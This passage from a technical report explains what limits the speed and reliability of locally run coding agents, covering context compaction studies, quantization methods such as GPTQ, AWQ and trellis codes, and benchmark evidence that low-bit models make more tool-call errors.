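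Judging by these figures, one agent on a local machine can therefore run about twice as fast at best. In a busy data center, other agents already use the spare computing capacity, and imec suspects that speculative decoding slowed down its largest model when many sessions ran at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* cites evidence that the technique can still help with larger batches, so whether it helps probably depends on the model and the software.

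### Weights in RAM or on disk

When software offloads some of a model's weights from graphics memory to RAM or disk, the time per token is the sum of the times needed to read each part:

seconds per token = GB in graphics memory ÷ its bandwidth + GB elsewhere ÷ the bandwidth there

When a model is split between fast and slow memory, reading the slow part soon takes up most of the time. A card that reads 1,000 GB per second can generate at most 37 tokens per second with a 27 GB dense model held entirely in its memory. If 7 GB of the model is in desktop RAM at 90 GB per second instead, the ceiling drops to 10. If that 7 GB is on a fast solid-state disk at 14 GB per second, the ceiling is about 2.

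MoE models run much better from RAM than dense models do. Qwen3.8 Flash Next takes up 88 GB at 4 bits but reads only about 3 GB per token, so a desktop with enough RAM could in principle generate 30 tokens per second without a graphics card. A card would still help with prefill.

The largest models are too slow to be practical when run from disk. Kimi K3 uses about 58 GB of weights per token, which the same fast disk takes four seconds to read if none of them are already in RAM. At that rate, writing 100,000 tokens would take nearly five days. Processing each long tool output would also require nearly all the experts, and reading the model's full 1.56 TB takes almost two minutes.

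### How long one task takes

The time a DeepSWE task takes depends mainly on how much the model writes. DeepSWE (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard as of June, lists averages from 46,000 output tokens per task for GPT-5.5 to 276,000 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a median of 78,000 across nine models. Qwen3.8-27B may write more than the median, because it averaged 52,000 to 58,000 tokens on imec's tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the DeepSWE page estimates that its own tasks take about twice as many. For a local agent, 100,000 tokens per task is a reasonable assumption.

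| Decode speed | 46,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 276,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 1 h 17 min | 2 h 47 min | 7 h 40 min |
| 70 tokens per second | 11 min | 24 min | 1 h 6 min |
| 200 tokens per second | 4 min | 8 min | 23 min |

These times cover only writing. If each of 150 tool calls takes five seconds, the tools add about 12 minutes on any machine. With prefix caching, prefill adds about a minute on a fast card and at least 15 minutes on a laptop.

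At 10 tokens per second, the task takes about three and a quarter hours. Kim allowed three hours per task, so this agent would run out of time even if it was on the way to a correct solution. At 70 tokens per second, the speed of Kim's card with a long context, the task takes about 37 minutes. At 200 tokens per second it takes about 22 minutes, so nearly tripling the decode speed cuts the total time by only two-fifths.

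McNulty and Copeland (2026), in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, report speeds of 200 to 250 tokens per second on their company's workstation. For everyday work they use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an RTX 5090, a consumer card, where it decodes more than twice as fast as their dense 27B model. They keep the dense model for planning and long sessions.

The harness also affects the time. On Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 669 seconds per task with the OpenCode harness and 1,193 with Claude Code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, and the model also solved more of them with OpenCode.

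### Runs that last a day

An agent that writes 70 tokens per second around the clock produces 6 million tokens a day, 23 times the context that Qwen3.8-27B supports without special settings. Long before the day ends, the harness has to free up space in the context, usually through context compaction. It prompts the model to summarize its work so far, clears the context, and has the model continue from the summary.

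*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much performance an agent loses when its history is compressed. It used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. For each task, a successful run was stopped partway through and a model compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary. Across twelve summarizing models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. It finished 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 62.0% with summaries from the open-weight Kimi K3, which came third.

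The test is harsher than normal use. The agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed, so any steps spent rediscovering something left fewer for the rest of the task. The programming runs also averaged only 8,800 tokens, and no harness would normally compact a run that short.

When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early.

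Results also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where the findings existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% because the edited files were still on disk. Even without a summary, an agent that inherited the files at the three-quarter point solved 71.9% of the programming tasks, compared with 15.6% for one that started over with the same number of steps left.

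This helps to explain the milder results in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The study ran agents on long projects, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program, and varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but on the research papers the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The study used few tasks and only two runs for each, so it could have missed small effects. A local agent on a card with little spare memory would also have to compact well below 160,000 tokens, and the GPT-5.3-Codex result suggests that some models perform badly with frequent compaction.

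Agents lost instructions more easily than progress. One of the projects came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that someone typed at the start may not be in any file.

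A mostly accurate summary can also cause problems. *CliffCompaction* (2026) argues that a model treats such a summary as complete and doesn't go back to the files, so its picture of the task becomes slightly less accurate with each compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents also misjudge their progress. Once recent events were summarized, they had a distorted effect on the agent's next action, though the experiments don't fully separate missing information from poor use of what remained.

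A larger context can avoid compaction, but models get less accurate as the text grows, even when it contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 14% to 85%. Better summaries are more promising. In *CompactionRL* (2026), changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 55.5%.

Errors have more chances to accumulate in a long run. At the DeepSWE pace of 150 calls in 50 minutes, an agent makes 4,320 calls a day. If one call in a thousand led to a mistake that the agent never noticed, and these mistakes were independent, 86% of 150-call tasks would be free of such mistakes, but only about 1% of day-long runs would be. Tests and error messages catch many mistakes, so the real odds may be better when the work is easy to check.

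Some agents stop making progress. With a harness called Pi, one or two of imec's agents repeatedly got stuck writing the same sentences, both with Qwen3.8-27B and with a larger model. imec's control software shut them down after four hours. An unattended agent needs a similar safeguard outside the model, because it can otherwise keep repeating itself for the rest of the day.

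## How quantization shrinks a model

Quantization saves memory and speeds up decoding, but it introduces a small error into almost every weight. Better methods make these errors smaller or move them to where they do less harm.

### Rounding to 4 bits

Four bits can encode 16 values, which the simplest method treats as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The software splits the weights into groups and chooses a step size, or scale, for each group. It divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. To use the weight, it multiplies the number by the step again. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) give this formula for the step in *AWQ*, where N is the number of bits:

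step = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1)

Suppose a group has six weights, and the largest in absolute value is −0.80. The step is then 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.1. If that weight were −4.00, the step would be 0.5. The table shows both cases.

| Weight | Code, step 0.1 | Restored | Error | Code, step 0.5 | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
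| −0.80 (or −4.00) | −8 | −0.80 | 0 | −8 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.47 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| −0.26 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The outlier itself has no error, but it raises the group's total error from 0.14 to 0.62. Two of the other weights become zero, and 0.31 and 0.47 become identical.

Smaller groups limit rounding error but need more scales. A 16-bit scale adds 0.125 bits per weight in a group of 128 and 1 bit per weight in a group of 16. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, uses an 8-bit scale for each group of 16, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

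With groups this small, plain rounding can work well. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding the open model Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 lowered its scores on six short benchmarks by an average of only 0.43 percentage points. The loss was small partly because the error each layer adds tends to point in the opposite direction to the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. The model acquires this property in training, and in an untrained copy with random weights the final error was 5.5 times larger. Even so, the quantized model's most likely next token differed from the original's at 8% to 13% of positions. Short benchmarks can hide such changes, which have more chances to matter when an agent writes 100,000 tokens.

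### GPTQ, AWQ and random rotations

Plain rounding makes each weight as accurate as possible, but the model's behavior depends on its layers' outputs. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) therefore rounds weights to minimize the error in each layer's output on a sample of ordinary text.

GPTQ records the layer's inputs on the sample and calculates how strongly they vary together. It then rounds the weights for one input, adjusts all the weights it hasn't rounded yet to compensate for the error, and moves on to the next input. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, their weights are 0.34 and 0.33, and the step is 0.1. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0.3, so their sum falls from 0.67 to 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0.4. The sum is now 0.7, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.07. If the inputs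 were unrelated, adjusting one weight couldn't make up for the error in the other.

In general, the adjustment to the remaining weights after rounding weight q is:

adjustment = −(weight − rounded weight) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × column q of H⁻¹

Here H is a table of how the inputs vary together, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Frantar and colleagues measured the benefit of GPTQ using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For OPT-175B, a large open model of the time, perplexity was 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it rose to 10.54 with plain rounding but only to 8.37 with GPTQ. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68. These tests used one scale for each row of weights, which makes plain rounding look worse than it does in NVFP4. Using a separate scale for each group of 128 weights lowered GPTQ's 3-bit perplexity to 8.45.

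AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest because their inputs are large. Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits reduced perplexity to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37.

Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one layer is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important weights by scaling them. It multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding. In the table above, the weight −0.26 has a rounding error of 0.04. Doubling it gives −0.52, which rounds to −0.5. With its input halved, this is equivalent to a weight of −0.25, so the error falls to 0.01. The step stays the same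 because −0.80 is still the largest weight. Too large a factor would increase the step and generally increase the rounding error of the other weights. In the OPT-6.7B test, doubling the important channels gave a perplexity of 11.92, and quadrupling them gave 12.36. Searching for the best factor for each channel lowered perplexity to 11.39, the same as keeping 1% of channels at 16 bits.

Random rotations spread outliers over many weights. The software multiplies the weight matrix by a rotation matrix and applies the matching rotation to the inputs, so the two cancel out. A simple rotation replaces four weights with four sums and differences of them, each divided by two. It turns 0.31, −4.00, 0.12 and 0.47 into −1.55, 1.98, −2.14 and 2.33. The largest value falls from 4.00 to 2.33, and the step shrinks with it. In a real layer, each new weight combines thousands of old ones, so the new weights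 follow a bell curve with few extreme values. The rotation adds some arithmetic whenever the model runs. *QuIP* (2023) introduced the technique for language models and reported the first usable results at 2 bits per weight.

### Vector codes, trellis codes and the 2-bit limit

Rounding weights one at a time wastes storage, even with the best possible choice of rounding values. A vector code matches a group of weights to an entry in a list, called a codebook, and stores the entry's number. At 2 bits per weight, a codebook for groups of eight weights has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, entries. Longer groups would be more accurate, but each additional weight makes the codebook four times longer.

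Trellis codes avoid this by letting neighboring weights share bits. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a code that stores one bit per weight but reads two at a time. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Moving along the string 0010110 one bit at a time, the software reads 00, 01, 10, 01, 11 and 10, which gives 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Each weight can take four values instead of the two that one bit normally allows. But neighboring values constrain each other, so the encoder has to search for the string that best fits the whole sequence of weights. QTIP itself uses a 16-bit window, which gives 65,536 possible values per weight, and encodes 256 weights together.

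Information theory sets a limit on what any code can achieve. For independent weights that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the smallest possible mean squared error is:

error = 4^(−bits per weight)

At 2 bits per weight, the lowest possible error is 1/16, or about 0.063. Tseng and colleagues report an error of 0.118 for the best code that rounds weights individually, 0.089 for a codebook that encodes eight weights together, and 0.069 for QTIP's trellis code. A perfect code would remove only about a tenth of QTIP's error. By the formula, the same reduction would take about 0.07 more bits per weight, or 240 megabytes in a model with 27 billion parameters. Adding a whole bit per weight would divide the error by four.

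Ordinary 4-bit formats are further from the limit. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026) calculates that plain 4-bit integers waste 0.86 of their 4 bits on such weights, while its trellis code wastes 0.07. Trellis codes used to be hard to decode quickly, but Balın's decoder needs only two multiplications and a 64-byte table per weight. Amazon has built it into its Trainium 4 chip.

With this code, the open model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.3% on five short tests at 4 bits, 70.5% at 3 bits and 67.4% at 2 bits, compared with 71.4% for the original model. Even a nearly perfect code therefore loses some accuracy at 2 bits. Other improvements are still possible, because the limit is calculated as if errors in all weights mattered equally, and in a real model some matter more than others.

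### Giving sensitive layers more bits

Mixed precision gives more bits to the parts of a model where errors do the most harm. Suppose two layers are the same size, and at 3 bits per weight the first adds 8 units of error to the model's predictions and the second adds 1, for a total of 9. Raising the first to 4 bits cuts its error to 2, and lowering the second to 2 bits raises its error to 4. The total falls to 6, and the file stays the same size. Because each bit changes the error about fourfold, moving a bit helps only if one layer is more than four times as sensitive as the other.

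Quantizing a real model involves hundreds of such choices. Kim treats them as a knapsack problem, in which the software picks a width for each part to minimize the total predicted loss within a set file size. The loss prediction fails at 1 bit. In one 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, raising 12 parts from 1 bit to 2 reduced the difference from the original model's predictions by 7.2%, far more than expected, while increasing the average by only 0.021 bits per weight. Kim therefore keeps every linear layer at 2 bits or more.

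Kim also divides the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, into 16 bands and gives more bits to likely tokens. In the 3-bit version, this reduced the difference from the original by another 12%. During development, switching to a trellis code had cut the difference by more than a factor of 3. All the later changes together, including those to the bit allocation and the calibration text, cut it by another factor of 2.7.

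Bits can also vary within a layer. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer step for inputs that the model can't predict from the others, then shrinks the rounded numbers with an ordinary data compressor. In theory, this comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit for any layer. GPTQ alone can fall much further short, but rotation closes most of the gap. Across 96 layers of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, GPTQ with rotation needed a median of 0.04 bits more than WaterSIC, and at most 0.36 (Li, 2026, *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*).

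These results assume fairly high precision and that the rounded values are then compressed, so they don't apply directly to ordinary files that store each value in a fixed number of bits. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (2026), a survey, finds rotated GPTQ nearly optimal and identifies very low bit rates as an area for further improvement.

### Training a model for low precision

The methods described so far, known as post-training quantization, compress a finished model, often within hours, so anyone with the weights can use them. Quantization-aware training instead lets the model adapt to the rounding as it trains. The model computes its output with rounded weights, while the software keeps a more precise copy and applies the updates to that copy. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the software calculates each update as if there were no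 rounding.

Quantization-aware training is much more expensive, but it isn't needed for the whole training run. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), the ParetoQ study tested models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters at 1 to 4 bits. It found that the best approach was to spend about 90% of the training budget at full precision, then switch to quantization-aware training.

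Some developers release the official version of a model at 4 bits, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. The published scores then already include any loss from quantization, and users don't need to compress the model themselves. But compressing such a model further saves less space. Going from 4 bits to 2 would roughly halve the file, while going from 16 bits to 2 would shrink it to about an eighth.

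Models trained at 1 to 2 bits per weight can be smaller still. Most use ternary weights, which are −1, 0 or +1 and take up about 1.58 bits each. Compressing a finished model this far is inefficient. Frantar and colleagues made OPT-175B work with ternary weights only by storing a separate scale for every group of eight weights, which took more space than their 2-bit versions of the model. A model trained with ternary weights needs fewer scales. At 27 billion parameters, it would take up about 5.3 GB, compared with 6.8 GB for Kim's 2-bit file.

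None of these studies trained a ternary model that large. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* describes Spectra, a family of ternary models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and *TernaryLM* (2026) trained one with only 132 million. ParetoQ found that models at 2 bits or fewer need more training text before they stop improving. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) warns that exporting a ternary model in BF16 can undo most of the weight changes from further training at a low learning rate. Ternary models are promising for small devices, but it is unclear whether they can compete with a good 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 2 or 3 bits.

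### Whether heavily trained models lose more

Developers now train small models on far more text than was once usual, and there is a widespread belief that this makes them harder to compress. It goes back to Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who trained 465 models at different sizes and precisions and fitted this formula to the damage from post-training quantization:

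added loss = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P ÷ c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits, and the other letters are constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter, and grows exponentially as bits are removed. Past some point, more training makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model packs more information into its weights, so errors in those weights do more harm.

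*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern in the Pythia models, where training on ten times as much text led to about 3.4 times as much damage from quantization.

A later paper, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), points to a different cause: the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The paper tracked open models of up to 32 billion parameters through training on up to 15 trillion tokens, while Kumar and colleagues had used mostly models of 30 to 220 million parameters and at most 26 billion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant through trillions of tokens and jumped only near the end of training, when the developers lowered the learning rate.

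Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had come down, quantization damaged all of them about equally. The researchers also reproduced the earlier result with Kumar's learning-rate schedule, but with another schedule the effect was weaker in a 70-million-parameter model and absent in a 160-million-parameter one. Higher learning rates and averaging several saved versions of a model both reduced the damage.

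This is good evidence that heavy training doesn't by itself make a model hard to compress. The question isn't fully settled, since *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error from 4-bit quantization-aware training also grows with the number of training tokens. But the effect seems small in practice at 3 bits and above. Kumar and colleagues' example of a heavily trained model is Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, lost less than a point at 3 bits in Balın's tests.

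### A larger model or more bits

Storing each parameter in fewer bits lets a larger model fit in the same amount of memory. For example, 13.5 GB can hold 6.75 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 27 billion at 4 bits or 54 billion at 2 bits.

For a similar amount of memory, a larger model quantized to as few as about 4 bits is clearly a better choice than a smaller model at higher precision. In the GPTQ tests, OPT-30B at 4 bits took about 15 GB and had a perplexity of 9.63, while OPT-6.7B at 16 bits took 13.4 GB and had a worse perplexity of 10.86. Going down to 3 bits wasn't worthwhile with the methods of the time. OPT-30B then took 11.3 GB and had a perplexity of 10.27, hardly better than the 10.31 that OPT-13B reached at 4 bits in 6.5 GB.

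Better methods have since lowered the best precision, though researchers disagree on how far. Tseng and colleagues found that 2-bit models made with QTIP improve more with size than even ideal 4-bit models. Lifar and colleagues list other estimates, from below 2 bits per parameter in ParetoQ to slightly above 3. ParetoQ's models adapted to low precision during training, which probably explains part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues fitted a formula to quantization-aware training that also predicts better results from more parameters at fewer bits when memory is the only constraint. This holds throughout the range they tested, from 12 bits down to 3, but models with more parameters take more compute to train.

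Someone who downloads a finished model can choose only among the sizes developers release. Qwen3.8-27B fits in 10.1 GB at 3 bits per weight, and Gemma 4 12B fits in the same space at more than 6. Both are dense, so they would decode at similar speeds with a short context, but the larger model needs more than twice as much arithmetic for prefill. For models compressed after training, the evidence favors a larger model at 3 or 4 bits over a model half its size at 6 or 8. Below 3 bits, the better choice depends on the quantization method and the task.

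## What quantization costs an agent

A quantized model can do almost as well as the original on exams and still be much worse at agent work. Kim's example is a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B made with a method called GSQ-RCO. It scored 96.9% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the original. But on DeepSWE it solved 63% as many tasks as the original.

A likely reason for this is that the original model solves nearly every AIME problem, so it can lose some ability before it starts to miss many. It solves only about 39% of DeepSWE tasks, and many of the others are near misses. In Kim's runs, the original model's solutions passed 83% of the new tests on average, so its failed solutions passed about 72%. DeepSWE counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so a small loss of ability can turn many successes into near misses. The length of the work doesn't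 fully explain the difference, since a reasoning model can also write at length on AIME, where Kim allowed up to 131,072 tokens per answer.

### Calibrating on agent sessions

Kim also blames the sample text used to calibrate methods such as GPTQ. It usually consists of short web passages, which look very different from an agent's tool calls.

Kim's method, NariQ, instead uses recordings of the BF16 model working as an agent on open-source projects. Kim removed every project that also appears in DeepSWE. NariQ compares the compressed model with the original only on the tokens that the original wrote. The compressed model still reads the tool outputs, but its predictions of them don't affect the result. If they did, a wrong character in a tool call would count no more than one in a long file listing.

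After choosing the compressed codes, NariQ adjusts the scales on sample text, and the choice of text can affect the model's performance. In one of Kim's tests, a 2-bit file adjusted only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME. The score rose to 86.0% when Kim added general material, such as mathematics, science and chat. The final recipe uses 70% coding sessions and 30% general material.

The table compares Kim's files with earlier ones for the same model. The UD files come from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models and also tested the earlier files. Percentages are relative to the BF16 model in the same harness.

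| File | Bits per weight | Harness | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | DeepSWE, % of BF16 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, % of BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | Claude Code | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| NariQ | 3.0 | Claude Code | 47 | 107 | 102 |
| NariQ | 2.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 105 | 96 |
| NariQ | 2.0 | Claude Code | 33 | 75 | 84 |
| Original | 16 | mini-swe-agent | 45.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | mini-swe-agent | 41.0 | 90 | 94 |
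| UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | mini-swe-agent | 42.5 | 93 | 96 |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | mini-swe-agent | 29.0 | 63 | 87 |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | mini-swe-agent | 11.0 | 24 | 73 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | mini-swe-agent | 33.0 | 72 | 90 |
| UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | mini-swe-agent | 14.5 | 32 | 69 |

Earlier files at or below 3 bits solved at most 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Kim's 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit files matched the original, and the 2.0-bit file solved a quarter fewer tasks.

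The files that solved more tasks than the original probably did so by chance. Kim ran each task once, and the 3.0-bit file passed 1.9 percentage points more of the new tests than the original, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so its true result could be a loss of about 4 points. For the 2.5-bit file, the true loss could be between 5 and 6 points. The 2.0-bit file passed 7.3 points fewer than the original, which is more clearly a real loss.

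The comparison with earlier files is less certain because Kim didn't run them in the same harness. Unsloth used mini-swe-agent and at least three attempts per task. The uncompressed model solved a similar share of tasks in the two harnesses, 39% and 40%. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running the model, lists a benchmark score of 42.2%. But a model damaged by quantization could still score higher in one harness than in the other. Kim also tested only one model and has a stake in the result, as a member of Nari Labs, which publishes the newer files. Even so, the gap between 107% and 63% at 3.0 bits is probably too large to be due entirely to the harness and chance.

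It is harder to tell which part of NariQ accounts for its success. EXL3 also uses trellis codes, and its 2.91-bit file solved only 11 tasks, so an efficient code isn't enough by itself. Kim's development tests don't isolate the effect of counting only the model's own tokens, because the same step also changed how the software chose the number of bits for each part of the model.

### Errors that the final score doesn't show

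Many studies find that quantizing a model to 4 bits causes little or no change in an agent's final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent may still make many more mistakes along the way. The paper uses τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the agent has tools for the company's systems, and the customer has tools for the phone, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off. The agent can't use the customer's tools, so it has to ask the customer to use them.

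Jang and colleagues ran 114 telecom tasks four times each with every model, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The table shows the final scores and the share of the agent's calls that named a tool it didn't have.

| Model | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Calls to nonexistent tools, 16 bits | Calls to nonexistent tools, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
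| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

None of the changes in score is statistically significant. But the 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B made 1,646 calls to tools it didn't have, compared with 649 for the original. Nearly all of these tools belonged to the customer. Only three of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the original model had never tried to use, so quantization mostly made an existing error more frequent. The error rate didn't rise at 8 bits.

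The score hardly changed because τ²-bench stops an agent only after ten failed calls, and the 4-bit agent averaged 3.6 per conversation, compared with 1.5 for the original. After at least one failed call, both versions recovered 55% of the time. The 4-bit agent reached the limit in 46 of 456 conversations, compared with 5 for the original, but it would probably have failed many of those tasks anyway.

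Jang and colleagues then used the recorded conversations to recalculate the scores as if the benchmark allowed fewer errors. The original led by 1.3 points with ten failed calls allowed, 7.5 points with five, and 16.7 points with two. The researchers didn't rerun the agents under a stricter limit, but the results suggest that a 4-bit agent could do much worse where a failed call has lasting effects or the system locks out a user after a few errors.

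Quantization did not harm Qwen3.6-27B, which Jang and colleagues explain by how close the scores of the model's options are. Rounding slightly changes the score of every possible next token, which can put the wrong tool first only if its score was already close to the right tool's. The original Qwen3.6-27B named a nonexistent tool only nine times in all its conversations, so it probably had few near-ties that rounding could reverse. Gemma 4 31B often chose wrongly even at 16 bits, which suggests that it had many.

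The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gemma 4 26B A4B had almost the same error rate as the 31B model at 16 bits, but quantization raised its total of such errors by only about 5%. The researchers also didn't record token probabilities, so they couldn't check directly how many choices were close. A high error rate before quantization is a warning sign, but it doesn't predict how much worse the compressed model will be.

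This kind of damage is easy to repair. When the harness responded to each failed call with a list of the available tools and a request to correct the mistake, the share of calls to nonexistent tools fell from 38.3% to 2.9% in the 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B. Its score rose to 71.3%, higher than the original model's score without this help. A harness could also prevent such calls altogether by restricting the tool names the model can write to those on its list.

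Quantization can also change how an agent reaches its answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 115 competition problems three times each, with up to five chances per problem to run their code. The 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it. A 4-bit version made with AWQ solved nearly as many, 25, but all of them after running code, so it had become dependent on feedback. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model for agents, changed in the opposite direction, making valid tool calls on 8.7% of problems at 16 bits but only 1.2% after 4-bit GPTQ quantization.

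### How errors add up over 150 steps

An average DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls, so even a small rise in the error rate can matter. Suppose each step has a fixed chance of a mistake, and one mistake that the agent doesn't repair ruins the task. If steps are independent:

chance of success = (1 − error rate × share of errors not repaired)^steps

With an error rate of 1% per step and no recovery, an agent finishes 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, of its 150-step tasks. If quantization raises the error rate to 2%, the agent finishes 5%. The table shows how recovery changes these results.

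| Errors per step | No recovery | 90% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 93% | 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 86% | 99% |
| 2% | 5% | 74% | 97% |

If the agent repairs 99% of its errors, doubling the error rate hardly affects its success rate. If it repairs 90%, doubling the error rate from 1% to 2% lowers success from 86% to 74%. If quantization also lowers the repair rate to 80%, success falls to 55%.

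A limit on the number of errors has a similar effect to the one Jang and colleagues found. Agents with error rates of 1% and 2% per step will both almost always make ten or fewer errors in 150 steps. But the first has an 81% chance of making at most two, while the second has only a 42% chance.

The same formula, used in reverse, can estimate error rates from Kim's results. Solving 44 of 113 tasks corresponds to an unrepaired error rate of about 0.63% per step, and solving 33 corresponds to 0.82%. One additional unrepaired error in roughly 500 steps would therefore explain the whole loss at 2.0 bits. A short exam could easily miss such a small change. This is only a rough estimate, since real errors aren't independent and an early misunderstanding can cause many later ones.

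Recovery also takes time. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B made 29% more tool calls per conversation than the original. These extra calls offset some of the speed an agent gains from smaller weights.

It is unclear whether quantization weakens recovery itself. Jang and colleagues found no difference, but the results in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) depended heavily on the test. Hu gave 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models 20 order-management tasks in which a tool failed once but worked if the agent tried again. Each version received five differently worded sets of instructions.

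On tasks that both versions could complete when no tool failed, 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate from tool failures was 0 to 20.2 points higher than the 4-bit version's, depending on the instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 8-bit version's rate ranged from 50 points lower to 35 points higher.

The scoring rules mattered as much as the instructions. With one set of instructions, 8-bit Llama scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version across all 20 tasks. When Hu rescored the same runs, rejecting badly formatted output and answers written as calculations, such as "200.0 * 0.5", the 4-bit version scored 15 points higher. With so few tasks and such unstable results, the study doesn't show that either precision is better at recovery.

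An agent is more likely to recover if something tells it what went wrong. In *SteerDistill*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) returned quantized agents to the point just before a mistake and let them try again. Given four attempts without new information, the agents chose a correct action at only 9.6% of these points. When the full-precision model explained what they had overlooked and refined its advice after each failure, the figure rose to 82.3%. The quantized agents could usually still carry out the right action but had missed a requirement or a fact about their surroundings. One tried to read a file before entering the folder that contained it, and another created the files it had to write but left some empty.

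### Smaller models and fewer bits

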